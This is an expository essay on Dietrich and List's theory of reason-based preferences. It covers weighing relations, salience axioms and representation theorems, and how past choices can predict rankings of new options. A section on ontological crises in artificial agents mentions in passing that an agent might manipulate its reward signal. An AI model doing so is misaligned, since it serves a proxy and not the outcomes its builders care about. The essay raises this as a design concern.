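# Reason-based preferences and the ranking of new options

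## Why a preference order is silent about new options

Reason-based preferences are preferences that an agent derives from those properties of the options that motivate the agent. The idea belongs to decision theory, which studies how agents choose and how they ought to. Franz Dietrich, of the Paris School of Economics, and Christian List, then at the London School of Economics, formalized it in a series of papers. Part of its appeal is that if people like things for their properties, someone who knows which properties a person likes should be able to work out how that person would rank something they have never encountered. The standard theory of choice gives little help with this, because a preference order ranks only the options it is defined over.

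### Preference orders

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation. A preference differs from liking something, which involves only one item, and from the impersonal claim that one thing is better than another. In symbols, x ≿ y means that the agent finds x at least as good as y. The agent strictly prefers x to y (x ≻ y) when x ≿ y holds and y ≿ x does not, and is indifferent between them when both hold.

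A preference order is a preference relation that is complete and transitive. Completeness means that for any two options x and y, x ≿ y or y ≿ x. Transitivity means that if x ≿ y and y ≿ z, then x ≿ z. Philosophers dispute both conditions, but both presuppose a less disputed point, that every preference relation is defined over a specified set of options. A complete order ranks only the options in that set.

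Dietrich and List (2016), in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, illustrate the classical theory with an apple, a banana and a coconut. These make seven possible menus, including those with a single fruit. The agent takes the apple whenever there is one, the banana when there is a banana but no apple, and the coconut when there is nothing else. The preference order apple ≻ banana ≻ coconut accounts for all seven choices. The claim that an agent's choices fit such an order can be refuted. For example, no preference order fits an agent who takes the apple from all three fruits but the banana when the coconut is removed.

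If a pineapple is added to the ranking of apple, banana and coconut, it could go above the apple, below the coconut or into either of the gaps between, or it could tie with any one of the three. That makes seven possible orders of the four fruits, all complete and transitive, and all consistent with the old ranking. Nothing in the old ranking favours any one of them. It does still imply that an agent whose preferences have held steady will not take the banana from a menu of apple, banana and pineapple, because it prefers the apple. But it does not determine whether the agent will take the apple or the pineapple.

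Economists often represent a preference order by a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to more preferred options, say 3 to the apple, 2 to the banana and 1 to the coconut. This does not rank the pineapple either, because the function has no value for it until someone assigns one.

### The predictive problem

Dietrich and List describe three weaknesses of the classical theory. One is that people often choose in ways no preference order fits. Another is that "I preferred it" is a poor answer to the question of why someone became a teacher and not a banker. The third concerns new options. They call it the predictive problem and credit it to the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez's 2009 book *Decision Theory and Rationality*. A theorist who infers a preference relation from an agent's past choices can use it to predict future ones only if the relation already ranks the options involved.

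A preference order over old options leaves an observer able to predict choices in two rather limited cases. In the first, the same menu comes round again, but then the observer can predict the choice from the record of past choices alone, without the preference relation. In the second, a new menu contains only old options. Suppose an observer has seen the agent choose the apple over the banana and the banana over the coconut, but has never seen a choice between apple and coconut. If the agent's preferences form an order, the observer can predict that the agent will choose the apple. To predict choices involving new options, the theorist has to extrapolate, and an order alone gives no basis for doing so. Dietrich and List contrast this with astronomers' use of past trajectories to predict eclipses that nobody has yet observed. They grant that economists who study consumer demand do sometimes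 extrapolate to new options.

Bermúdez's complaint applies to assessing choices as well as predicting them. Lara Buchak (2009), in her review of *Decision Theory and Rationality*, reports that he examines three uses of decision theory: guiding an agent's choices, assessing them, and explaining and predicting them. Bermúdez argues that if preference is simply whatever choice reveals, the theory cannot restrict choice in novel situations and so is too weak a standard for assessing choices. Someone who takes the pineapple over the apple has revealed one more preference, and a critic has no earlier preference that the choice contradicts.

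Buchak also distinguishes the observer's position from the agent's. An observer predicting a choice must assume something about how the agent will choose in novel circumstances, but the agent, while still deliberating, may need to see that choice as indeterminate. A rule for extending preferences can therefore be used to predict choices or to advise the agent, and a rule that does one well may not do the other well.

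The order doesn't determine where the pineapple ranks because it lists the fruits without their properties. Two people can share the order apple ≻ banana ≻ coconut, one because she wants fruit that is easy to eat and the other because he likes a sharp taste. The pineapple is sharp and needs a knife, so it would rank low for her and high for him. Dietrich and List propose adding such properties to the theory. In their supermarket example, a shopper sees each yoghurt as a small bundle of properties, such as low-fat and fruit-flavoured, and ignores the rest, such as whether the label has an odd number of letters. A new yoghurt may have only properties that the shopper has weighed many times before. The economist Kelvin Lancaster had already built a theory of consumer demand on the characteristics of goods in 1966. *Where do preferences come from?* (Dietrich and List, 2013) adds an agent whose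 attention may shift from some properties to others while the underlying ranking of property combinations stays the same.

### When the picture of the world changes

Adding the pineapple leaves the rest of the world unchanged, but sometimes an agent changes its mind about what the world contains. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction to that field for mathematicians, defines a world model as an agent's "account of how the world works", which the world may or may not match. A world model is also called an "ontology", a word that emphasizes what exists and what states the world can be in. An agent can state its goals in terms of those things and states, and goals stated this way depend on the model.

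Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) describes an agent whose goal is stated in terms of its world model. When the agent replaces that model with a better one, the goal may not be well defined in the new model. This is an ontological crisis, and the agent cannot make plans towards its goal until it resolves the crisis.

His example is an agent that learned classical physics and wants to keep a region of space at a particular temperature. In the agent's model, the movement of atoms determines the temperature, and the temperature determines how good a state of the world is, so the utility function takes moving atoms as its input. Then the agent adopts quantum physics. Atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and the new model may not refer to them at all. The utility function has not changed, but the new model contains nothing it can take as input.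 Quantum theory does have its own concept of temperature, but the agent's goal referred to the movement of atoms, so the agent needs some reason to accept the quantum quantity as the successor to the old one.

This raises the same problem for a preference order as the pineapple did, but on a much larger scale. The old order ranked only the states of the old model, so every state of the new model is a new option, and the order doesn't rank any two of them. De Blanc considers avoiding the problem by defining the goal over the agent's own percepts, since the set of possible percept sequences stays the same whichever model the agent believes. He finds this unsatisfactory because an agent's builders care about what happens in the environment, and a reward signal is only a proxy for that, which the agent may try to manipulate. He instead proposes a method for translating states of the new model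 into states of the old. He notes that humans go through ontological crises too, and suggests finding out how they cope.

### Four kinds of novelty

An option can be new in several ways, and each poses a different difficulty for a rule that ranks options by their properties. The mildest novelty is a new combination of familiar properties. For example, a diner who likes both ice cream and smoked salmon might see "smoked-salmon ice cream" on a menu. The diner knows what each part is like but not what they are like together, and liking each separately does not determine whether the diner will like the combination.

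Two properties may also have always occurred together in past options, while a new option has only one of them. Dietrich and List mention a set of election candidates in which the people aged 50 or over are exactly those with at least 25 years of political experience. Such properties are called coextensive because the same options have them. A voter who has always backed these candidates may care about age, experience or both, and the voting record fits all three. If a sixty-year-old who entered politics last year then stands for election, the voter's ranking of this candidate may depend on which of these they care about, which the record doesn't show.

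Some new options have a property that the agent has never considered. Dietrich and List (2013), in *A reason-based theory of rational choice*, give a deliberately trivial example. If someone's picture of the world doesn't distinguish between an even and an odd number of grains of sand, the evenness of the number cannot motivate that person's choices. A more serious example is a shopper who has always chosen shirts by colour, fit and price, and then learns for the first time that some shirts come from sweatshops. Philosophers call gaining a new distinction like this awareness growth. It differs from knowing about a property and not caring, as many people know about sustainable farming but ignore it when they buy yoghurt. It also differs from ordinary learning, in which an agent finds out which of several possibilities they had already considered is true. Bayes's rule, the usual formal account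 of learning, covers only ordinary learning because, as Dietrich and List point out, it requires the agent to have given every relevant outcome some probability beforehand.

Finally, when an agent's world model changes, a property it cares about can end up applying to nothing, or corresponding to several properties in the new model. If a house-hunter who has always refused haunted houses stops believing in ghosts, no house counts as haunted any more. A collector who prizes jade learns that the name covers two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite, and has to decide whether to prize both. The agent with the temperature goal faces the same problem.

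An option can be new in more than one of these ways. Until recently, being meat and coming from a slaughterhouse went together, but meat grown from cells in a vat has only the first property. It also has the property of being grown in a vat, which most diners had never had reason to think about.

### What a principled ranking requires

The question in each of the four cases is whether grounding preferences in properties yields a principled ranking of the new options. It is easy to produce some ranking. For example, the agent's ranking of apple, banana and coconut happens to be alphabetical, so the rule "take the fruit whose name comes first" fits every choice the agent has made and ranks the pineapple last.

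This rule is determinate because it selects one of the seven rankings that the old preferences allow. Determinacy is desirable, though some gaps in a person's preferences may not permit it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts such gaps by whether and how the person could fill them. Some gaps can be filled in exactly one way, as when the person already has a complete ranking that reflection would uncover. Others can be filled in several ways, and it is undetermined which one the person will end up with. Still others cannot be filled at all. For example, a person may be unable to say which is worse, the death of two acquaintances or the death of a friend.

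The alphabetical rule is unsuitable because it is arbitrary. In German, the other fruits keep their old order (Apfel, Banane, Kokosnuss), but pineapple is "Ananas", so the same rule puts it first. A ranking that changes with the language does not depend on anything about the fruit. De Blanc similarly holds that a translation between two world models should depend on their structure and not on the labels of their states.

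A principled ranking also has to be faithful to what the agent cared about, because a rule can be determinate and independent of labels and still be wrong about the agent. For example, ranking fruit by how easy it is to eat puts the pineapple between the banana and the coconut in every language, but that ranking is wrong if the agent was choosing fruit for its sharpness. Faithfulness is the hardest of the three requirements to check, because the agent's past choices may fit the right property and the wrong one equally well. After an ontological crisis, this requirement is hard even to state, since what the agent cared about may not exist.

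Determinacy and faithfulness can also conflict. If the agent's concerns do not settle how two options compare, a rule that ranks them anyway relies on something other than those concerns. For example, the diner may have no preference yet between smoked-salmon ice cream and vanilla. A principled rule may therefore leave some new options unranked, but only where the agent's concerns do not settle the comparison.

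## The Dietrich–List model: preferences derived from salient properties

To rank new options in a way that is faithful to what the agent cares about, a theory that derives preferences from properties must keep track of which properties motivate the agent and how the agent ranks combinations of them. In *Where do preferences come from?*, Dietrich and List represent these with two separate mathematical objects. They present the same model in different terms in *A reason-based theory of rational choice*, published in the philosophy journal *Noûs*. There they describe a property of an option as a proposition that is true of the option, and they call the properties that motivate the agent the agent's "motivating reasons".

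### Options, properties and motivational states

The model starts from a set X of options. These may be cakes, jobs, policies or complete descriptions of how the world might go, as long as they exclude one another and together cover every relevant possibility. The model initially assumes no uncertainty about what each option involves.

A second set, P, contains properties. Each property divides X into the options that have it, called its extension, and the options that lack it. Price, which comes in degrees, can be represented by several yes-or-no properties, such as "costs less than £5". *Where do preferences come from?* allows differently described properties to have the same extension, because the description of an option can affect people's attitude to it. The theorems also hold if properties with the same extension are counted as one.

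At any given time, only some properties affect the agent's preferences. These salient properties make up the agent's motivational state, M, a subset of P. For example, after a gallstone attack, someone may start ranking meals by whether they are healthy instead of whether they taste rich. M can include properties that no single option has together, since an agent's motives may conflict.

Some subsets of P may be psychologically impossible as motivational states, because some properties crowd out others. A person who focuses on the payment for an act may overlook the good it does. Dietrich and List take this example from Richard Titmuss, who compared paid blood donation in the United States with unpaid donation in Britain.

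A full description of an agent includes one preference order over X for each possible motivational state. The agent holds only one of these orders at a time and is usually unaware of the others, which are the preferences it would have if different properties were salient.

What connects the orders is the weighing relation, written ≥, which ranks property bundles. Let M(x) stand for the set of properties in M that option x has. The agent's preferences are property-based if there is a single weighing relation such that, for all options x and y and every possible motivational state M,

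x ≿ y in state M if and only if M(x) ≥ M(y).

The agent finds x at least as good as y exactly when the weighing relation ranks x's salient properties at least as high as y's. Properties outside M do not affect the agent's preference.

### Four cakes

Dietrich and List illustrate the definition with four cakes and two properties, sweet (S) and healthy (H). It helps to give the cakes names. The date cake is sweet and healthy, the oat cake is healthy but not sweet, the chocolate cake is sweet but unhealthy, and the potato cake is neither sweet nor healthy. Either property can be salient with or without the other, so there are four possible motivational states. The agent's weighing relation is

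{S, H} > {H} > {S} > ∅,

where ∅ is the empty bundle. The table gives the bundle that stands for each cake in each state, and the preferences that result.

| Salient properties | Date | Oat | Chocolate | Potato | Preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S and H | {S, H} | {H} | {S} | ∅ | date ≻ oat ≻ chocolate ≻ potato |
| S only | {S} | ∅ | {S} | ∅ | date ∼ chocolate ≻ oat ∼ potato |
| H only | {H} | {H} | ∅ | ∅ | date ∼ oat ≻ chocolate ∼ potato |
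| neither | ∅ | ∅ | ∅ | ∅ | all four tie |

The agent prefers the oat cake to the chocolate cake when both properties are salient, and the chocolate cake when only sweetness is. The only change is that it no longer takes health into account. It has learned nothing new about the cakes, and it ranks the bundles as it did before.

Suppose the baker now brings out a fig cake, which is sweet and healthy. In every state it has the same bundle as the date cake, so the two tie. The old preference orders could not rank the fig cake, but the weighing relation can, because it ranks bundles and already covers this one.

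### Two axioms and a theorem

An agent could have unrelated preference orders in the four states, and then no single weighing relation would generate them all. Dietrich and List show that two axioms rule this out.

Axiom 1 requires the agent to be indifferent between options that have the same salient properties. In symbols, if M(x) = M(y), then x ∼ y in state M.

Under Axiom 2, the agent's preference between x and y stays the same when more properties become salient, provided that neither x nor y has any of the newly salient properties. Formally, if M and N are possible motivational states with M ⊆ N, and neither x nor y has any property that is in N but not in M, then x ≿ y in state M if and only if x ≿ y in state N.

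The agent's preferences over the cakes satisfy both axioms. For example, when health becomes salient as well as sweetness, the agent still prefers the chocolate cake to the potato cake. Axiom 2 requires this because neither cake is healthy. The axiom allows the tie between the date cake and the chocolate cake to break, because the date cake is healthy.

The representation theorem assumes that the set of possible motivational states is closed under intersection. This means that if M and N are possible states, then so is M ∩ N, the state in which only the properties common to both are salient. Under this assumption, the agent's preferences satisfy Axioms 1 and 2 if and only if they are property-based.

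Property-based preferences satisfy the axioms because two options with the same bundle must tie, and newly salient properties that neither option has do not change either bundle. Proving the converse requires constructing a weighing relation from the preferences. The obvious method is to rank bundle A at least as high as bundle B if, in some state, the agent weakly prefers an option whose bundle is A to an option whose bundle is B. This works only if all comparisons of the same two bundles give the same result.

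For example, two rows of the table compare {S} with the empty bundle. When both properties are salient, the chocolate cake has the bundle {S} and the potato cake has the empty one. When only sweetness is salient, the date cake has {S} and the oat cake has the empty bundle. Suppose the agent prefers chocolate to potato when both properties are salient. Neither cake is healthy, so by Axiom 2 the agent still prefers chocolate to potato when only sweetness is salient. By Axiom 1, the agent is then indifferent between date and chocolate, and between oat and potato. So the agent must prefer date to oat.

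The general proof works the same way. Let x and y have bundles A and B in state M, and let x′ and y′ have the same two bundles in state N. Every property in A or B belongs to both M and N, so all four options keep their bundles in M ∩ N. Moving from M ∩ N to M adds only properties that x and y both lack, so by Axiom 2 the preference between x and y stays the same. The same is true of x′ and y′ when moving from M ∩ N to N. By Axiom 1, x ties with x′ and y ties with y′ in M ∩ N. The comparison of x with y in M must therefore agree with the comparison of x′ with y′ in N.

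Without M ∩ N the argument has no meeting point, and the theorem fails. Dietrich and List give an abstract counterexample, which is easier to follow with hotels. One hotel is by the sea and has a pool, another is by the sea and serves breakfast, and a plain hotel has none of these three properties. The possible states are {sea, pool}, {sea, breakfast} and {sea, pool, breakfast}. The guest's preferences are:

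- in {sea, pool}: breakfast hotel ≻ pool hotel ∼ plain hotel;
- in {sea, breakfast}: breakfast hotel ∼ plain hotel ≻ pool hotel;
- in {sea, pool, breakfast}: all three tie.

Both axioms hold. But when the sea and the pool are salient, the breakfast hotel's bundle is {sea}, and the guest prefers that hotel to the plain one, so {sea} must rank above the empty bundle. When the sea and breakfast are salient, the pool hotel's bundle is {sea}, and the guest prefers the plain hotel, so {sea} must rank below the empty bundle. No weighing relation can rank {sea} both above and below the empty bundle. The axioms would rule out this pattern if the sea could be salient by itself.

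Closure under intersection is a fairly mild condition. It allows some properties to be always salient, and it allows payment and charity to crowd each other out, provided there is also a state in which neither is salient. With ten properties there can be as many as 1,024 motivational states, each with its own preference order. Under the theorem, a single ranking of bundles generates all of these orders.

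### Separable weighing relations

Axiom 2 does not cover newly salient properties that both options have. Axiom 3 is stronger, and requires the agent's preference between x and y to stay the same whenever each newly salient property belongs to both options or to neither.

This excludes some reasonable preferences. Someone who ignores temperature may prefer a bottle of red wine to a bottle of white. If both bottles are cold and their coldness becomes salient, the same person may prefer the white. This person ranks {red} above the empty bundle but {cold} above {red, cold}. Axiom 2 permits this change of preference, but Axiom 3 forbids it. Dietrich and List generally defend only Axiom 2 because they want to allow the effect of one property to depend on which others are salient.

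A weighing relation is separable if adding the same further properties to two bundles never changes their ranking. Formally, A ≥ B if and only if A ∪ T ≥ B ∪ T, where T is any set of properties that shares no member with A or B and that an option could have together with either one. The cake ranking is separable, but the drinker's is not. Dietrich and List prove that if every subset of a possible motivational state is also possible, then preferences satisfy Axioms 1 and 3 if and only if some separable weighing relation generates them.

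The proof ranks any two bundles by deleting the properties they share and comparing what is left. For example, {sweet, healthy} ranks above {healthy} if and only if {sweet} ranks above the empty bundle. The proof needs the condition on subsets because deleting a shared property corresponds to a state in which that property is not salient. If the agent had only one possible state, no property could become salient, and Axiom 3 would hold trivially no matter how the properties interacted.

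An earlier version of the model, in Dietrich and List's *A Model of Non-Informational Preference Change* (2011), describes options by their positions on several dimensions, such as how sweet or how expensive a wine is. If preferences are continuous and at least three dimensions can each affect them without the others, the axioms imply that the agent gives each position a value and ranks options by the sum of their values on the salient dimensions. The 2013 papers treat this additive ranking as a special case.

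### Where the weighing relation is unique

All of an agent's preference orders, one for each motivational state, may not be enough to determine its whole weighing relation. Dietrich and List prove that two weighing relations generate the same preference orders exactly when they agree on every pair of bundles that occur together in some motivational state, so the relations can differ on any other pair. Two bundles occur together in a motivational state M if one option has the first as its bundle in M and another option has the second.

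In the cake example, the agent's preferences fully determine the weighing relation, because the agent compares all four bundles when both properties are salient. But suppose that sweetness and health are never salient together, and that the agent prefers sweet cakes when sweetness is salient and healthy cakes when health is. It then never compares {S} with {H}, so its preferences are the same whichever of the two the weighing relation ranks higher.

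A missing option can have the same effect. Suppose that all four states are possible but that X contains only the date, oat and potato cakes. The agent's preferences determine that {S, H} > {H} > ∅ when both properties are salient, and that {S} > ∅ when only sweetness is. They do not determine how {S} compares with {H} or with {S, H}, because no cake in X is sweet but unhealthy. If the baker introduces the chocolate cake while both properties are salient, the old preferences place it above the potato cake but do not determine how it compares with the other two. If the weighing relation is separable, the date cake must rank above the chocolate cake, because {H} ranks above the empty bundle, but the oat cake could still rank above or below the chocolate cake.

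In the *Noûs* paper, Dietrich and List remark that the pairs of bundles left open do not really matter for the agent's rational choices. This is correct as long as X contains every option the agent will face and the agent's possible motivational states stay the same. It stops being correct when a new option arrives, because that option may be the first to make the agent compare the bundles in one of these pairs.

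The preferences in each state require the weighing relation to be complete and transitive only among the bundles that occur together in that state. Across states, the relation may have gaps and may even be intransitive.

### Two readings of the weighing relation

The formula leaves open what the weighing relation represents about an agent. On the thinnest reading, A ≥ B means that the agent is disposed to weakly prefer an option whose salient properties are those in A to one whose salient properties are those in B. On a richer reading, which Dietrich and List call "cognitivist", it means that the agent judges A to be at least as good a combination of properties as B. Such judgements might be true or false, and what makes them so might or might not depend on the agent. Dietrich and List stay neutral between these two readings and add that the agent may have no conscious access to its weighing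 relation. They also offer a "double-ontology" reading, on which the weighing relation is a preference relation over options as the agent perceives them.

The difference matters most for pairs of bundles that the agent has never had to compare. An agent can have a disposition that nothing has yet triggered, just as a glass can be fragile without ever having broken. So there may be a fact about how the agent would rank {S} against {H}, even though an observer cannot infer it from the agent's preferences over the old cakes. If the weighing relation consists of judgements, an observer could also ask the agent, which may be able to report whether it thinks health is more important than sweetness. But the agent may have formed no judgement, or may be mistaken about its own judgements.

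The judgement reading also fits more naturally with giving advice. In the *Noûs* paper, Dietrich and List replace the properties that motivate the agent with those that ought to, so that the formula yields the preferences the agent ought to have. A critic can then fault an agent for considering the wrong properties or for weighing the right ones badly. In their example, a policy maker favours invading an oil-producing country because this promises cheap oil, which explains the preference but does not justify it.

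### How a property becomes motivating

To apply the formula, we have to specify which properties are in M. Salience is primitive in the model, and Dietrich and List leave it to psychology to explain. They sketch three accounts of how a property comes to motivate an agent.

On the simplest account, a property becomes motivating as soon as the agent conceptualizes it, that is, distinguishes the options that have it from those that lack it. Conceptualizing a property seems necessary for being motivated by it, as the example of the grains of sand suggests, but the yoghurt buyers who ignore sustainable farming show that it is hardly sufficient.

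Another account requires qualitative understanding. The policy maker may know in the abstract that an invasion would lead to war but not be moved by this because he does not grasp what war is like. Hearing someone describe living through a war could change that. Dietrich and List admit that this account needs a clear distinction between abstract and qualitative understanding, which they do not supply.

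On a third account, a property motivates an agent when the agent attends to it or uses it as a criterion in forming preferences. This fits the common observation in psychology that people cannot attend to everything they know. It also allows for reflection, because an agent can ask which considerations deserve attention and then attend to those.

Axiom 1 has a different status under each account. If an agent conceptualizes only the properties that are salient to it, it cannot distinguish two options that differ only in other respects, so it is indifferent between them almost by definition. Much the same is true if the agent attends to nothing else. If motivation depends on qualitative understanding, Axiom 1 becomes a psychological hypothesis that could be false, because properties that people know about only in the abstract might still affect their preferences.

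The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Dietrich and List on reasons*, objects that none of this gives an informative account of salience. He imagines someone who prefers coffee to peppermint tea for its taste, when the coffee happens to come in red cups and the tea in blue ones. A model in which the colour of the cup is the only salient property predicts the same preference. Stipulating that a property is salient if and only if it is a reason for the agent's preferences would exclude the colour of the cup, but then salience could not be used to explain what reasons are, and it would be unclear what salience has to do with attention.

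The objection does not affect the theorems, which take the motivational states as given, but it limits what the model can be used to predict about new options. If the café starts serving coffee in blue cups and tea in red ones, the two hypotheses about M yield opposite predictions, and the weighing relation gives no basis for choosing between them.

### The Bordeaux case

Axiom 2 seems plausible in ordinary cases. Beginning to care whether there is Bordeaux at dinner should not affect how someone ranks two dinners without wine. Dietrich and List consider an apparent counterexample. A man prefers McDonald's to an organic vegan restaurant for teetotallers. Then the presence of Bordeaux at dinner becomes salient to him. This gives him a more sophisticated attitude to food, and he comes to prefer the organic restaurant. Neither restaurant serves wine, so a newly salient property that neither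 option has appears to have reversed his preference.

They reply that the story leaves out one of the newly salient properties. The sophistication of the food has come to matter to him as well as the wine, and the organic restaurant has sophisticated food. Since one of the two options has a newly salient property, Axiom 2 does not apply.

This is a plausible account of the man, but a defender of the axiom could answer any counterexample in the same way. Two options nearly always differ in some property, and the defender can always propose that this property has just become salient. Whether that is a weakness depends on the status of the axioms. In their 2011 paper, Dietrich and List distinguish two readings of the closely related axioms in that paper's model. On the first, the axioms are substantive claims about psychology, so there must be some evidence of what is salient to an agent apart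 from its preferences. On the second, they are constraints on describing the agent correctly, so an apparent violation shows that the theorist has picked the wrong properties. The Bordeaux reply is then legitimate but automatic, and the man's change of heart provides no evidence for the axiom.

The reply does have consequences when the theorist applies it to further options. If the newly salient property is sophisticated food, the man should also think better of a French bistro that uses no organic ingredients. If he does not, the theorist proposed the wrong property. General assumptions about salience can also make the model testable. Dietrich and List point out that an agent with at most three salient properties at a time can distinguish no more than eight levels of preference, because three properties form only 2³ = 8 bundles. An agent who ranked nine options without ties would refute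 that assumption.

### What stays fixed and what varies

In standard decision theory, an agent's preference order over fully described outcomes is stable, and only its beliefs change. In Dietrich and List's model, the weighing relation is stable and the motivational state varies. Together, these determine the agent's preferences over options, so those preferences can change even when the agent learns nothing.

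Dietrich and List apply this to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 units of money if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets nothing. Suppose every player ranks bundles by the total money mentioned in them. For a self-interested player, only their own payoff is salient, so defecting is better whatever the other player does (3 against 2, or 1 against 0). For an other-regarding player, both payoffs are salient, so cooperating is better, again whatever the other player does (4 against 3, or 3 against 2). The two players have opposite preferences about what to do even though they have the same weighing relation.

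The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* (2025) describes another model, in which an agent ranks properties by priority and their preferences change when their priorities do. A house-buyer who puts cost before quality and quality before neighbourhood will compare two houses by cost, and will look at quality only if the costs are equal. Dietrich and List can represent this buyer as an agent with a single motivational state, but they would usually explain a change in preferences by a change in which properties are salient.

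A change of salience also differs from learning in that properties can lose salience as well as gain it. In the 2011 paper, Dietrich and List mention a poor person who gradually becomes rich, stops caring about the features of policies that matter to the poor, and starts to notice those that matter to the rich. This person may still know everything they knew about poverty.

Old preferences can guide the ranking of new options only because the weighing relation, which ranks bundles of properties, stays fixed when the agent's attention shifts. But this stability also limits the changes that the model can describe. In the cake example, the agent can stop caring about sweetness but can never come to prefer the less sweet of two equally healthy cakes, because no motivational state produces that preference. Someone who comes to find sugar disgusting has either acquired a new weighing relation or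 begun to notice a further property of sweet cakes. Dietrich and List leave open whether deliberation can change the weighing relation.

### Uncertain prospects

People often give reasons that do not look like salient properties. Schwarz gives the example of someone who carries an umbrella because it is raining. This person cares about staying dry and has no desire for rain. The rain is a reason for carrying the umbrella because it makes the umbrella likely to keep them dry. To represent such choices, the model has to cover actions with uncertain outcomes.

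Dietrich and List extend the model to prospects in the *Noûs* paper. A prospect is a probability distribution over the options in X. In each motivational state, the agent ranks prospects by expected utility, which is the average of the possible outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. Axiom 1 carries over to prospects that are certain to yield a particular option. Under the new version of Axiom 2, the agent's preference between two prospects stays the same when more properties become salient, provided those properties have zero probability under both prospects.

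These axioms hold if and only if a single weighing relation over probability distributions of bundles generates all the agent's preferences. The result is simpler if, for every bundle, X contains an option whose properties in P are exactly those in the bundle, as in the four-cake example. The agent then has a weighing function W that assigns a number to each bundle, and the utility of option x in state M is W(M(x)).

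Suppose W assigns 10 to {S, H}, 6 to {H}, 3 to {S} and 0 to the empty bundle. The agent can choose the oat cake or a closed box that is equally likely to contain the date cake or the potato cake. When both properties are salient, the oat cake is worth 6 and the box 5, so the agent takes the oat cake. When only sweetness is salient, the oat cake is worth 0 and the box 1.5, so the agent takes the box.

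W contains more information than a ranking of bundles. If W assigned {H} a value of 4 instead of 6, the bundles would keep their order, but the agent would take the box when both properties were salient. W's values are unique up to the choice of a zero point and a unit, as with the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales, and again only for the bundles that figure in the agent's preferences. Standard expected utility theory is the special case in which the motivational state never changes and includes enough properties to allow any assignment of utilities to the options.

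## Extending observed choices to new options

The 2013 papers take the agent's motivational state as given, but an observer predicting what the agent will do with a new option usually has only a record of past choices. Dietrich and List address this case in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*. They let the context determine which properties are salient, and they state exactly when past choices yield a prediction for a new context.

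### Properties of options and of contexts

A context offers the agent a set of options. It can also include the circumstances, such as the music playing in the supermarket, the temperature of the room, or whether the agent is drunk. In the 2016 framework a property belongs to an option in a context, and there are three kinds:

- An option property depends only on the option. A low-fat yoghurt is low-fat in every shop.
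- A context property depends only on the context, such as whether the shop stocks premium brands or plays music.
- A relational property depends on both, such as being the cheapest yoghurt on the shelf.

A new option can change the relational properties of existing options. When a cheaper yoghurt reaches the shelf, the previously cheapest one loses that property, although it has not itself changed. A shopper who cares about which yoghurt is cheapest may then rank the old yoghurts differently.

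A reasons structure consists of a salience function and a weighing relation. The salience function M assigns to each context K the set M(K) of properties that are salient to the agent in K. The weighing relation is the same in every context. The one constraint Dietrich and List impose on the salience function is that the same properties are salient in any two contexts with the same context properties. A theorist who thinks that a shopper cared about price on Monday and flavour on Tuesday must therefore identify a difference in context properties between the two occasions.

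Let P(x, K) be the full bundle of option x in context K, meaning all the properties that x has there. The option as perceived, written x_K, contains only those properties in P(x, K) that also belong to M(K). The agent chooses x from the options on offer in K if and only if

x_K ≥ y_K for every option y on offer in K.

If several options meet this condition, they tie.

"All the properties" here means all those on a list, P, which the theorist draws up in advance. By leaving a property off the list, the theorist assumes that it makes no difference to the agent's choices. Dietrich and List call this an auxiliary hypothesis and point out that practically every scientific theory relies on such hypotheses. The list should not include too many properties. If it includes, for every option and every context, the property of being that option in that context, then some reasons structure will fit any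 choices the agent makes, because the theorist can always say that the agent prefers "the apple on Monday" to "the banana on Monday". Such a structure predicts nothing, since no new context shares these properties with an old one.

### Bonnie, Pauline and William

The 2016 paper illustrates the framework with guests taking fruit from a basket at a dinner party, an example adapted from the economist Amartya Sen. The basket may hold apples, bananas, chocolate-covered pears and other fruit, and each fruit is big, medium or small. Of the five properties listed, "big", "medium" and "small" are option properties. "Chocolate-offering" is a context property, which a basket has if it contains at least one chocolate-covered fruit. "Polite" is a relational property, which a fruit has if it is not the last of its kind in the basket.

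Bonnie always takes the largest fruit. Only the three sizes are ever salient to her, and her weighing relation is {big} > {medium} > {small}.

Pauline avoids taking the last fruit of its kind, and cares about size only after that. Size and politeness are always salient to her, and her weighing relation is

{big, polite} > {medium, polite} > {small, polite} > {big} > {medium} > {small}.

A person offered two small apples and a big banana takes an apple, because it is impolite to take the last fruit of its kind. If someone else takes one of the apples first, she takes the banana, because each remaining fruit is the last of its kind and the banana is bigger. No preference order over the fruit fits both choices, but her reasons structure does, because taking an apple is polite only when another apple is left.

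William has the same weighing relation as Pauline, but politeness is salient to him only when the basket contains no chocolate, because the smell of chocolate makes him lose his inhibitions. If the host adds a small chocolate-covered pear to the two small apples and the big banana, William takes the banana.

### The three predictors

Suppose an observer has recorded an agent's choices in some contexts and has found a reasons structure that explains them all. To make predictions, the observer extends this structure to new contexts. The weighing relation stays the same, and so do the salient properties in the observed contexts. The observer still has to work out which properties will be salient in a new context K, and whether K is similar enough to the observed contexts for a prediction. Dietrich and List define three predictors, which require different degrees of similarity:

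- The cautious predictor covers K if K offers exactly the same full bundles as some observed context.
- The semi-courageous predictor covers K if K has the same context properties as some observed context, and if the options in K, as the agent perceives them, form the same set of bundles as in some observed context. These can be two different observed contexts.
- The courageous predictor keeps the condition on perceived options, but K has to match an observed context only in its causally relevant context properties.

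In the contexts it covers, each predictor predicts that the agent will choose the options whose perceived bundles rank highest. It makes no prediction in other contexts.

A context property is causally relevant if its presence or absence can affect which properties are salient. More exactly, there must be two observed contexts, one with the property and one without it, in which different properties are salient, and no third observed context whose context properties lie strictly between theirs. If the observer has seen William choose both with and without chocolate in the basket, "chocolate-offering" is causally relevant for him.

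The condition about a third context prevents incidental differences from counting as causally relevant. Suppose the observer has seen William at parties with both music and chocolate, with only one of them, and with neither. William behaves differently at a quiet party without chocolate and at a musical party with it, but this does not make music causally relevant, because the musical party without chocolate lies between the two. If music and chocolate had always come together, both would count as causally relevant. The courageous predictor would then make no prediction for a party with music and no chocolate, since it would be impossible to tell from the record which of the two affects William.

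Dietrich and List prove that the causally relevant properties together determine which properties are salient, provided each context has finitely many context properties. So if K has the same causally relevant properties as several observed contexts, the same properties are salient in all of them, and the courageous predictor can take M(K) from any one.

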